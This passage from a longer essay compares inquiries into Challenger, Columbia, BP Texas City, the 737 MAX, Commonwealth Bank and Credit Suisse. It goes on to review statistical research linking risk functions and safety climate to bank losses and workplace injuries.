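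Those staff had missed a pattern in their own data. Inspectors found only one damaged O-ring in this type of joint from the first nine flights, but more than half of the missions from the tenth onward had some damage or leakage. Technicians had doubled the air pressure they used to test the joints, which sometimes blew holes in the protective putty and gave hot gas a path to the rings. The commission thought this was a likely cause of the damage, but in the summer of 1985 project staff told Moore that the higher pressure was the solution. Aldrich's office heard little of this because in 1983 NASA had stopped requiring project managers to report safety problems and trends to it. The safety director at the Johnson Space Center had proposed that change to streamline the system now that the shuttle was officially in routine operation.

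On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the booster motors, learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had the worst leakage so far. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that the new limit might delay the launch until April. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately, and their discussion lasted about thirty. Four senior managers made the final decision without the engineers, after one of them told the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, to put on his management hat. The company then recommended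 launching. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its motors were ready. That night, he said, he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove the opposite, but "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

Reinartz and Mulloy did not pass the warning on. At about 11:30 p.m. they telephoned Aldrich to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the O-rings were an issue for his level of management and that his level had resolved it. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objection.

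The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process and a tendency among Marshall's managers to keep serious problems to themselves. It also concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its advice to accommodate a major customer. But the commission's remedies were mostly structural. It told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programmes it checked, under an official who reported to the head of NASA. It also wanted the programme manager to control funding for all shuttle work, and NASA to set a flight rate that its resources could sustain.

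### How an exception becomes normal

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, summarises the commission's verdict as a "predictable accident", in which managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan re-examined the same records in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and disagreed. She argued that the managers had mostly followed the rules, which had led them to accept more and more damage, and that they had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

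She calls this process the normalisation of deviance. It starts when a test or flight damages a part more than the design allows. Engineers recognise the problem, study it and conclude that the part can tolerate that much damage. A review board formally accepts the risk, and the shuttle flies and returns safely. When worse damage appears, the engineers compare it with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design. Each safe return seems to confirm their analysis.

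The original booster design allowed for no erosion of the O-rings. By 1985, Marshall's reviewers were predicting how deep the erosion would be. For one type of joint, they expected at most 0.070 inches on the first ring and 0.004 inches on the backup. A flight that April came back with 0.171 inches on the first ring, more than twice the predicted maximum, and 0.032 inches on the backup, eight times the maximum. NASA responded with a launch constraint, which is a formal reason not to fly, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row.

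In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) read Vaughan as describing several overlapping social, political and economic conditions that hid the danger. On this reading, a company could not protect itself just by telling staff to follow procedure, because Marshall's staff were following procedure when they officially accepted the damage. They saw the warning signs, measured them and signed forms about them, whereas the drift Rasmussen described can happen without any visible sign.

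The testimony partly supports Vaughan. Aldrich told the commission that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the rules for reporting anomalies never applied. The erosion could therefore go unreported without anyone hiding it. But the commission also found that Marshall had broken NASA's rules by not telling Aldrich's office about launch constraints.

The right fix depends on which reading is correct. If managers knew they were taking a serious gamble, a company could punish them or hire better ones. But if honest people reached the same result by following procedure, their replacements probably would too, so the company would need someone outside the group to keep comparing each result with the original standard.

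### Columbia, after the reforms

NASA created the new safety office within months of the accident. According to NASA, the new associate administrator reported directly to the head of the agency and came from an outside company, the Martin Marietta Corporation. Congress's auditors at the GAO concluded in *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987) that NASA had addressed, or was addressing, the intent of all 39 of the commission's recommendations.

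On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that, despite the post-Challenger reforms, the new safety chief had never had direct authority over safety across the agency. Safety staff at the field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. The same auditors had reported this in 1990, three years after their favourable review, and had called for central funding, which NASA never introduced.

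NASA's safety system weakened further from 1996, when a single contractor took over much of the work of running the shuttle and NASA gave up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. An official safety panel reviewed the contract that year and found no unacceptable risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that NASA was using past success to justify greater risks. In 2002 a task force found that NASA still had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed three "keys" for certifying a launch, one of them held by an independent safety body, which would have given safety staff the authority to stop a launch.

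NASA had also grown used to foam striking the shuttle, as it had to O-ring damage. The original design did not allow for foam strikes. But NASA had expected launch and re-entry to damage the heat-resistant tiles and had budgeted for replacing them from the start, so staff came to treat foam damage as part of the same maintenance job. They described a new strike as "in-family" if it resembled earlier ones. In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck one of the boosters. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers classified this strike as less serious than similar earlier losses of foam and postponed the deadline for a solution until after Columbia's next flight.

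Columbia's engineers had days to make their case, while Thiokol's had had one evening. They asked for pictures of the wing from the Defense Department, but managers cancelled the first request and apologised to the department because the request had not gone through the proper channels. Managers then told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures but did not say how. The engineers needed the pictures to learn whether the damage was dangerous, so they were in much the same position as Lund in 1986. They presented an analysis they described as incomplete and uncertain. A manager condensed it into a short verbal briefing for the team in charge of the mission, and the briefing omitted the uncertainties. Linda Ham, who chaired that team, kept describing foam as a maintenance problem. She was also due to help manage the next launch, which a long investigation would have delayed.

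The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's culture and structure, taken together, as much weight in the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle. NASA officials had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the mere glimmer of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice. It considered improving procedures or grounding the shuttle, but chose to recommend changing who controlled the shuttle's technology. An independent technical authority would own the safety requirements and decide on every waiver, so that managers with a schedule to meet could no longer waive the rules for themselves. The board expected people inside NASA to resist the changes.

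A general verdict on NASA's culture seems too broad, because during the same years NASA also stopped launches, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring and cracked parts in the fuel system. The same managers, under the same budget and schedule pressure, stopped launches when they could see how a fault would destroy the vehicle but flew when they had already classified the fault as a maintenance issue. How they classified each problem seems to have mattered more than any general willingness to take risks.

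Columbia is also weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it first appears. She testified to the board, then joined its staff and helped write its comparison of the two accidents. The parallels are real and well documented, but the board didn't arrive at them independently of her.

### An oil refinery with a good injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state. The Baker Panel, which reported in January 2007, examined safety at BP's five American refineries and left the exact cause of the explosion to other investigators.

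BP had safety policies, audits, and safety staff at each refinery. Before the explosion at Texas City, audits and a survey of workers had described decaying equipment and a fear of catastrophe there, and the refinery's managers knew a good deal about both. Executives in London received a weaker version of these warnings and mostly followed the injury rate, which was good. That rate counts cuts, falls and sprains, so it doesn't measure process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. A refinery can improve its injury rate for years by making people wear gloves and hold handrails, even while its pipes corrode.

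The panel's main criticism was that BP's leaders had mistaken personal safety for process safety. They had not made process safety a core value across all five refineries, and they had given refinery managers wide discretion without making clear what they expected on process safety. The panel wanted visible leadership from the top, a more trusting culture, better measures of process safety and stronger audits. It also asked for an independent monitor to report to BP's board for at least five years.

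### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of data from a single faulty sensor.

The formal check in this case was partly outside the company's chain of command. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees certify parts of an aircraft. Boeing pays them, but they must represent the FAA when they do this work. In September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that this arrangement had failed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to react when MCAS switched on by mistake, and he judged that such a delay could be catastrophic. Some of the employees representing the FAA knew about the test and did not tell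 the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, about four in ten respondents reported undue pressure.

Kroll and colleagues describe another way Boeing weakened the check. The company argued to regulators that the success of a similar system on the KC-46, a military tanker, was enough evidence. But the two versions differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences.

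The House committee blamed pressure on Boeing to keep up with Airbus, a habit of concealing information, the divided loyalty of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, and weak supervision by the FAA. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the agency tighter control over those employees and required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

That panel reported in February 2024, five years after the second crash, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found that senior managers and other staff had quite different ideas of the company's safety culture, and that many employees did not trust the channels for raising concerns. Boeing had changed its reporting lines to protect the people who certified its aircraft, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them, for instance through their pay.

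### Warnings that reached the top of two banks

Top managers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had heard the warning, so better reporting was not the obvious remedy there. In 2017 the country's financial intelligence agency took the bank to court over weak controls on money laundering, including more than 53,000 late reports of large cash deposits. The banking supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), appointed a panel of three to find out how a well-run and highly profitable bank had let this happen. The panel published its prudential inquiry in 2018.

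The bank had three lines, a risk committee and an audit committee. Its internal auditors had repeatedly given the money-laundering controls their worst rating. The directors received these reports but did not insist that executives fix the problem, or ask hard enough why it kept coming back. The panel thought that years of high profits had made the bank complacent. Staff were courteous, worked by consensus and trusted one another's good intentions, so they rarely challenged one another. This behavior closely resembles Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence. Often nobody could tell which executive was responsible for a problem, and executives rarely lost much pay over one.

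The panel blamed culture more directly than the Rogers Commission had, but many of its 35 recommendations dealt with things a supervisor can check. It wanted the board to oversee risk more actively, each executive to have clear responsibilities, and pay to fall when risk management failed. APRA also made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until it had made the required changes, which gave shareholders a reason to want them finished.

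At Credit Suisse, the people who managed the risk had the facts available to them. The bank lost about $5.5 billion after its client Archegos collapsed in March 2021. Archegos was a private investment firm that had borrowed heavily to bet on a small number of shares. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board and reported that July.

Credit Suisse had limits on how much it could stand to lose from a client, a risk team inside the business, a separate credit risk department and a committee for its most worrying clients. The head of the risk team inside the business had previously worked in sales. One client, Archegos, repeatedly exceeded its limits. Staff proposed making it post more cash as its bets became riskier, but Archegos kept putting off the discussion and the bank kept waiting. The committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again in early March 2021, less than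 three weeks before it collapsed, but neither time made Archegos post the extra cash. The bank's loss equalled more than 300 years of income from Archegos at the 2020 level of about $16 million.

Paul, Weiss found no fraud. It concluded that the bank had the necessary controls but its staff failed to use them. The firm described a careless attitude to risk and too little sense of responsibility for it. It recommended more experienced risk staff with more authority, collateral requirements that would rise automatically with risk, and faster escalation when a client broke a limit. The bank dismissed nine people and took back or cancelled about $70 million of 23 people's pay.

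| Case | Where the warning stopped | What the investigators blamed | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Marshall's project managers | Poor communication, weak safety staff, schedule pressure | Independent safety office |
| Columbia | The team in charge of the mission | Culture and structure together | Separate authority over technical rules and waivers |
| Texas City | Between the refinery and the executives | Leadership and process safety culture | New measures, audits and an outside monitor |
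| 737 MAX | Boeing staff who acted for the FAA | Commercial pressure, concealment, weak supervision | Tighter FAA control and a review of culture |
| Commonwealth Bank | Directors and senior executives | Complacency and unclear responsibility | Clear responsibilities, pay cuts, extra capital |
| Credit Suisse | Risk managers and their committee | Failure to use existing controls | Stronger risk staff and automatic collateral |

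### Hopkins on where BP's culture came from

Andrew Hopkins accepts much of what the Baker Panel found at BP but thinks it didn't go far enough in explaining the company's culture. If BP's managers neglected process safety because of the culture, the origin of that culture still needs explaining. His explanation, which he developed in *Failure to Learn* (2008) and later books, starts with the company's head office.

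BP had divided itself into business units, and each unit's leader ran it almost as a separate company. Head office set financial targets and largely let the leaders decide how to meet them. A refinery manager who had to cut costs could postpone maintenance or reduce training, and the engineers who might have objected worked for him. No senior engineer outside the refinery had the authority to overrule him.

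Bonuses had the same effect, because they depended mainly on profit and cost. Safety counted for a small part, and BP measured it by the injury rate. Major explosions are so rare that most managers will never have one, whatever they do about maintenance. A manager could therefore let the equipment decay, collect both parts of the bonus and move to a better job before anything went wrong. Even a manager who wasn't callous could do this by focusing on what the company measured.

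In Hopkins's account, the culture consists of the habits people formed under these conditions. Supervisors got used to running faulty equipment, and workers stopped reporting problems that nobody had the money to fix. A campaign about values would not have changed their managers' targets. Hopkins would have the engineers report to a central risk office instead of the refinery manager, and he would also change the managers' bonuses. Leaks and alarms happen often enough to be measured, so a company could pay managers for reducing them instead of waiting for an explosion.

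Challenger offers some support for this. The commission complained that Marshall tended to keep problems to itself, which sounds like a cultural problem. But it also found that project managers felt more accountable to their own centre than to the shuttle programme. Aldrich testified that the money for new tests of the joint went directly from headquarters to Marshall. He said that if it had gone through his office, he would have known something was wrong. Marshall's managers had little need to tell him about problems, and this may well be why they got into the habit of not doing so.

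BP's other refineries are harder for Hopkins to explain. All five had the same head office and broadly the same rules on pay, so they should have had similar cultures, but the Baker Panel found large differences. Workers at Cherry Point, in Washington state, described an open and trusting workplace, and those at Carson, in California, were also fairly positive. The panel was much more critical of Texas City, Toledo and Whiting. BP had bought Cherry Point and Carson from another oil company, Arco, in 2000, while Texas City and Whiting had come from Amoco. Each pair seems to have kept some of its previous owner's habits. Hopkins could reply that those owners' structures had created the habits in the first place. Even so, a culture that lasts for years under a new owner doesn't depend only on the current structure, and a board that changes the structure may have to wait a long time for the culture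 to change.

NASA created a central safety office after Challenger and still lost Columbia, but this does not show that structural reform fails. Hopkins's remedy is to move authority and pay, whereas NASA had mainly changed titles. The new office controlled neither the field centres' money nor the decision to launch. The Columbia board held a similar view to Hopkins's, since it blamed culture in strong terms but chose to change who controlled the rules. The case shows that an agency can satisfy its auditors without carrying out structural reform. Hopkins's theory doesn't explain why NASA's leaders preferred to do that. The board's explanation was that the White House and Congress kept demanding more flights for less money.

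BP eventually did something close to what Hopkins recommends. In April 2010, three years after the Baker Panel reported, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded while working on a BP well, killing 11 people. BP then set up a central safety division with the power to intervene in any of its operations. For the last quarter of that year, it based bonuses on safety alone. Any later improvement could also have come from BP's new chief executive, its enormous legal bills or the attention of every regulator it dealt with.

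The bank inquiries suggest a limit to Hopkins's argument. Credit Suisse had a credit risk department outside the business, and Commonwealth Bank's auditors reported to the board. These reporting lines were already fairly close to what he recommends, but the people who received the reports did not act. Pay could explain some of this inaction, as both inquiries found that managers had lost little money over earlier failures of risk management. If so, the inquiries support Hopkins's argument about incentives more than his argument about reporting lines.

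### What investigators know that managers did not

Each of these inquiries began with a known disaster and worked backwards. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told an ending judged it much more likely than the others did, and tended to believe they would have expected it anyway. Investigators have the same problem, and they also know which of several hundred documents turned out to matter.

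The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was aware of the problem of hindsight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, had compared flying with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette. The board objected that a person who plays Russian roulette knows he might die, while NASA's managers were looking at one small problem at a time and saw no such danger. Several good flights followed most of the bad ones. The board tried to reconstruct what managers believed at each point, which helps, but its investigators still knew the outcome.

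A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If every shuttle flight had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row, NASA's record before Challenger, would be about 62%. The chance of 87 in a row, the number between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, would still be about 17%. Managers who took confidence from those records were wrong, but the mistake is easy to make, and most organisations that make it never have an inquiry.

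Hindsight also affects investigators' conclusions about what would otherwise have happened. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched Challenger if the top decision-makers had known all the facts. Its best evidence is that the launch director and the head of the Marshall centre both said so, but they were speaking at a public hearing after seven people had died, and it is hard to imagine either of them giving a different answer.

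Another contractor's warning that morning gives a reason to doubt that Thiokol's would have stopped the launch if it had reached senior managers. Thick ice had formed on the tower beside the shuttle, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried that pieces would fly up and damage it. By its own account, Rockwell told the final management meeting that it could not assure NASA that the launch was safe. Aldrich heard this in person but went ahead because NASA's engineers had calculated that the ice would miss. Rockwell's warning was vaguer than Thiokol's, and the commission agreed that Rockwell had not clearly opposed the launch. Still, its doubts reached managers who never heard Thiokol's, and they did not stop the launch. The ice turned out not to have caused the accident, and few people outside NASA would have heard of either warning if the O-rings had held.

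### The organisations nobody investigated

Another limitation is that the six cases were chosen because they ended badly. If 800 of 1,000 companies had complacent managers, and 1% of companies suffered a disaster whether or not their managers were complacent, inquiries into the ten disasters would find complacent managers in about eight. The reports would look consistent and persuasive even though complacency had no effect. Discovering this would require also looking at the 990 companies that had no disaster.

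Inquiries seldom compare the organisation that failed with ones that have better safety records, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board tried. It compared NASA with the US Navy's programmes for submarine safety and nuclear propulsion, and with the Aerospace Corporation, an independent body that checks rockets for the Air Force. The board noted that the Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Rockets that the Aerospace Corporation checked had failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. In all three programmes, people outside the project's management controlled the technical rules.

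These examples are useful, but the board chose them because they were successful. Studying only successes has the same weakness as studying only failures, since some unsuccessful programmes may also have had independent technical authorities. The board acknowledged that the organisations differed from NASA in size, complexity and mission. The Air Force may also have used more reliable rockets than commercial customers did, regardless of who checked them. The National Academies committee similarly mentions the aluminium company Alcoa, which became very safe and very profitable under Paul O'Neill between 1989 and 2000, but one chief executive's success can't show how often his methods work elsewhere.

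Several of the cases offered better comparisons. Archegos borrowed from a number of large banks, and all of them faced its collapse in the same week. Nomura lost nearly $3 billion and Morgan Stanley about $900 million, while Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank lost little or nothing. Paul, Weiss investigated only Credit Suisse, its client. An investigator with access to all the banks could have asked whether those that avoided large losses had stronger risk functions, demanded more collateral or simply sold their shares a few hours earlier.

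After its inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, APRA asked 36 of Australia's largest banks, insurers and pension funds to assess themselves against the same findings. Many reported similar weaknesses, especially unclear responsibility and slow repairs to known problems. The weaknesses may have been less dangerous than the inquiry implied, since most of these companies had not had a comparable scandal. Some of them may also have been lucky. Later in 2019, the financial intelligence agency that had sued Commonwealth Bank also sued Westpac, one of its biggest rivals, over more than 23 million breaches of the money-laundering rules. Companies assessing themselves for a regulator also have reasons to report the same weaknesses as their peers.

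A convincing test would require judging an organisation before anyone knew the outcome. The review of Boeing's safety culture came close by chance. The reviewers had done most of their work when a panel covering an unused door blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, so few of their interviews could have been influenced by it. But the review was set up because of the two earlier 737 MAX crashes, and it covered no other manufacturer.

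Researchers could do the same thing deliberately by rating the risk functions, pay and culture of a group of similar companies on a fixed scale, sealing the ratings and waiting to see how the companies fare. They could also take old records of warnings, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and ask experienced engineers which warnings should have stopped the work. NASA's files would suit this well because they include warnings about wiring that grounded the shuttle, ice that proved harmless and O-rings that proved fatal. If the engineers could not tell these apart without knowing the outcomes, the managers' failure would look more like bad luck and less like bad culture.

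Disasters are too rare to be a study's only outcome. A researcher who followed 50 companies for ten years might see one or two, or none. She would do better to count things that happen every year, such as fines, large losses and launches that managers postponed after a warning. Hundreds of banks have to report losses and penalties in a standard form, so researchers can compare those that got into trouble with those that didn't.

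## Statistical studies of culture, structure and harm

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, large American banks differed widely in how much power they gave their chief risk officers. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) found that banks with more powerful risk functions did better in the crisis. Studies comparing factories, hospitals and other workplaces have found that those with a better safety climate tend to have somewhat fewer injuries. In both fields, it is hard to work out what causes what.

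### Banks with powerful risk officers

The sample was 72 listed bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. At the end of 2007 they held 78% of the assets of the US banking system. Ellul and Yerramilli went through their public filings back to 1994 and scored each bank in each year on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether she was among the five best-paid people in the company
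- how her pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

They combined the six measures into an index that mostly reflects how much standing the risk function has. Recording only whether a bank had a chief risk officer would have been of little use, because 40% of the banks had one in 1994 and all of them did by 2008. The officer's standing varied much more. Over the whole period, the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people only about a fifth of the time, and in 69% of cases no independent director on the risk committee had any experience in finance.

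The main outcome was tail risk, meaning the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. The average bank lost 4.7% on such a day. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between banks) had 5.4% lower tail risk the next year, so it lost about 4.4% on a bad day. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, tail risk was 13.2% lower, which is a loss of about 4.1%. Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 also had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis.

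But a cautious bank might take fewer risks and also choose to have a powerful risk officer, even if the officer's power didn't reduce the risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time helps address this, because a culture that never changes can't explain why a bank became safer after its index rose. The association was stronger in this comparison, so a permanently cautious culture probably did not produce it. A change in attitude still could have, for example if a chief executive frightened by a bad year sold risky assets and promoted the risk officer in the same month.

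To test whether changing attitudes to risk explained the result, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how far other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. A change in one bank's attitude should not affect what its peers had done years earlier, and the result held. But banks of similar size also share regulators and lines of business, which could affect their later risk in other ways. Another test used each bank's own history, but the check on its validity gave a p-value of 1, which statisticians often take as a sign that the check could not have detected a problem. Ellul and Yerramilli think that risk functions restrain risk and that changing attitudes affect both the functions and the risk, but they say these two effects are very difficult to separate.

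It is also unclear how the risk officers would have made the difference. Banks with a high index seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the very large holdings of the biggest banks. A board also cannot tell from the results which part of the index to copy. Higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with the risk officer's relative pay, while lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with the quality of the risk committee. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, neither part was significantly related to tail risk on its own.

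The study found no relationship between tail risk and how strongly the chief executive's pay rewarded a higher or more volatile share price. This is weak evidence against the argument from incentives, because the pay data covered only the larger banks and excluded the traders, whose bonuses worried Landier and colleagues. Banks with more institutional shareholders, such as investment funds, did have higher tail risk. That fits an older argument that diversified investors encourage banks to gamble when deposit insurance bears part of the losses.

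### The same banks, hit twice

In 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt and markets fell around the world. Citigroup and Chase Manhattan lost about half their market value within two months, according to *Bank Performance in 1998 Explains Performance during the Recent Crisis*, a summary from NBER, an American economic research institute. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, found that banks that did badly in 1998 also tended to do badly in 2007–2008, the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned from the first crisis. Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2012) adds that these banks were also more likely to fail.

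The effect was about as large as that of leverage (how much a bank had borrowed relative to its own capital). It did not depend on the bank having the same chief executive in both crises, so whatever made these banks fragile could persist after a chief executive left. Losses in 2007 can't have caused losses in 1998, which rules out reverse causation.

A lasting risk culture could explain the result, but so could a lasting business model. Banks that did badly in both crises tended to have more leverage, rely more on short-term funding and grow faster. A bank that has to renew its borrowing every few days is in danger in any panic, whatever its staff believe about risk. Its managers may have chosen that funding because of the bank's culture or because it was cheap.

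Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next decade. Nearly all the banks strengthened their risk functions after 1999, but the hardest hit did so no more than the rest. They had the most reason to change their structure but apparently didn't think so. It is therefore risky to assume that a strong risk function would work equally well everywhere. The banks that built one voluntarily may also have been the most willing to listen to it, so a law forcing the others to copy them might have had less effect.

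### Safety climate and injuries

Research on culture relies mostly on questionnaires about safety climate. Researchers compare the answers with injuries and report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A negative correlation means that workplaces with a better climate tend to have fewer injuries, and zero means no such pattern. A meta-analysis pools the correlations from many studies.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) drew on 90 studies of people including steelworkers, restaurant staff, Swedish fishermen and infantry soldiers. The correlation between one worker's view of the climate and injuries was −0.14, while the correlation between a group's shared view and the group's injuries was −0.39. Squared, these figures mean that climate is associated with about 2% of the variation in injuries between individuals and about 15% of the variation between groups.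 A view shared by a whole group is more likely to reflect actual conditions in the workplace than one worker's opinion, which may depend as much on the worker as on the employer.

The group result did not depend on workers reporting their own injuries. It was stronger in studies that used medical or official records (−0.42) than in those that used workers' own reports (−0.21), though only two samples used such reports. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time, so most could not show whether the climate or the injuries came first.

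*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) sorted studies by the order of events. The table shows the main results. Serious injuries are those that needed more than first aid. The two samples in that row are also among the 11 in the row above.

| First measurement | Second measurement | Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Shared climate | 10 | −0.29 |
| Shared climate | All injuries counted | 11 | −0.24 |
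| Shared climate | Serious injuries only | 2 | −0.08 |
| Injuries | One worker's view of the climate | 32 | −0.16 |

Past injuries predicted the shared climate at least as well as the climate predicted later injuries. This makes sense, since people who have just seen a colleague hurt will think less of their employer's attention to safety. Beus and colleagues conclude that injuries are the better predictor, but the margins of error overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. For individual workers, they found 32 samples that measured injuries first and only one study that measured climate first. Much of the evidence cited for the effect of climate on injuries could equally well show the reverse.

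The correlation of −0.24 with later injuries is more useful, because those injuries hadn't happened when staff filled in the questionnaire. But dangerous workplaces tend to stay dangerous, so earlier injuries could explain part of this correlation. Suppose that climate has no effect on injuries, and that a workplace's injury rate in one period correlates at 0.5 with its rate in the next. Last year's injuries would lower the climate score and also predict next year's injuries, so climate and later injuries would have a correlation of about −0.29 × 0.5, or −0.15. That is more than half of the −0.24, though the 0.5 is only an assumption.

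Climate may have a clearer connection with speaking up. Christian and colleagues separated following the rules from voluntary acts such as helping co-workers, raising concerns and whistle-blowing. Individual workers' views of the climate correlated at 0.48 with rule-following and 0.59 with the voluntary acts. The margins of error overlap, and nearly all of these workers were rating their own behaviour. But the pattern makes sense, because it is much easier for a company to order the evaluator to run a test than to order her to mention a result that worries her.

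Pressure at work may reduce safety simply by exhausting staff, apart from any effect of bonuses. *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) pooled 203 samples with 186,440 people and found that hazards and complex work are associated with burnout, and that burnt-out people work less safely. In every industry studied, a supportive environment explained the most variation in burnout, engagement and safety. This suggests that exhaustion can make staff careless before a launch, even if nobody has decided that profit matters more than safety. The direction of cause is again uncertain, since exhausted people may judge their colleagues and managers more harshly.

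### Why better teams can report more errors

All this research depends on a reliable count of harm, but a good culture can raise the recorded count. In 1996 Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies teams, published a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. Units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork more highly had higher recorded error rates, although she had expected better-led teams to make fewer errors.

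She argued that nurses in those units were less afraid to discuss mistakes, so more mistakes came to light. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, visited the units and ranked them by how open they were. His ranking closely matched the recorded rates. The study covered only eight units and did not establish how many errors each had made, but the problem it identified applies to any organisation that counts what its own staff report.

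Suppose one hospital unit makes 10 errors in a month and reports 6 of them, while another makes 20 and reports 4. A director who relied on these reports would praise the second unit, which made twice as many errors. If she also paid a bonus for low error counts, the first unit would soon learn to report less.

She could get closer to the truth by having an auditor search half of each unit's patient files. In the first unit, the auditor might find 5 errors, of which staff had reported 3. That suggests a reporting rate of 60%, and dividing the unit's 6 reported errors by 0.6 gives the true figure of 10. In the second unit, he might find 10 errors, of which staff had reported 2, and dividing its 4 reported errors by 0.2 gives 20. The method would still miss errors that never reached the files, and those are probably more common where people are afraid.

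Under-reporting is common outside hospitals too. Beus and colleagues cite an American government audit which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses may go unreported, partly because of fear of discipline and the loss of bonuses. If workplaces with a good climate report more of their injuries, studies that rely on reports will underestimate its benefit. Reverse causation biases the results in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which error is larger. The bank studies avoid much of the reporting problem because a bank can't hide a fall in its share price.

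The same applies to the evaluator's company. If its log contains many alarming test results and near misses, its models may be unusually dangerous or its staff unusually honest, and the number of entries alone is not enough to tell which.

### Whether questionnaires can measure culture

Frank Guldenmund, a Dutch safety researcher, argued in 2007 that safety questionnaires measure attitudes, largely toward management, rather than the underlying culture. Employees' answers can't easily reveal the shared assumptions that Schein considered the deepest level of a culture. For example, a NASA engineer in 1985 could have sincerely agreed that safety came first while also assuming that some damage to the O-rings was normal.

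The questionnaires differ widely even as measures of attitudes. The 29 that Beus and colleagues obtained had between 3 and 69 questions each. Some asked about things outside Beus and colleagues' definition of safety climate, such as how dangerous the job is. A firefighter can reasonably think that her job is dangerous and that her employer takes good care of her. Questionnaires with more of these questions were more strongly linked to past injuries, although Beus and colleagues had expected the questions to weaken the link. One likely reason is that people who have seen accidents say their work is dangerous, which is true but reveals little about the culture. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* adds that most studies of these questionnaires had not compared the answers with accident rates or any other measure of safety.

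The surveys can still be useful despite Guldenmund's criticism. If a low score in January predicts injuries in June, a manager has a reason to investigate, whatever the score measures. The criticism matters more when she tries to raise the score, because a campaign might improve what people say about management without changing what they do when a shipment is late.

In 2018 Elizabeth Sheedy and Barbara Griffin, two Australian researchers, published a similar survey of what staff in several large banks thought of their employers' risk culture. Scores differed between business units of the same bank, and senior managers rated the culture more favourably than the people below them did. Where staff rated the culture more highly, they also reported better behaviour around risk.

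The differences between units are useful because units of one bank share a board and a chief risk officer. Those can't explain why one unit scores higher than another, but local managers, targets and bonuses might. The main weakness is that the same staff described both the culture and the behaviour. Someone who likes her employer may rate both generously, and an employee who hides losses is unlikely to admit it in her employer's survey.

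### Telling culture from structure

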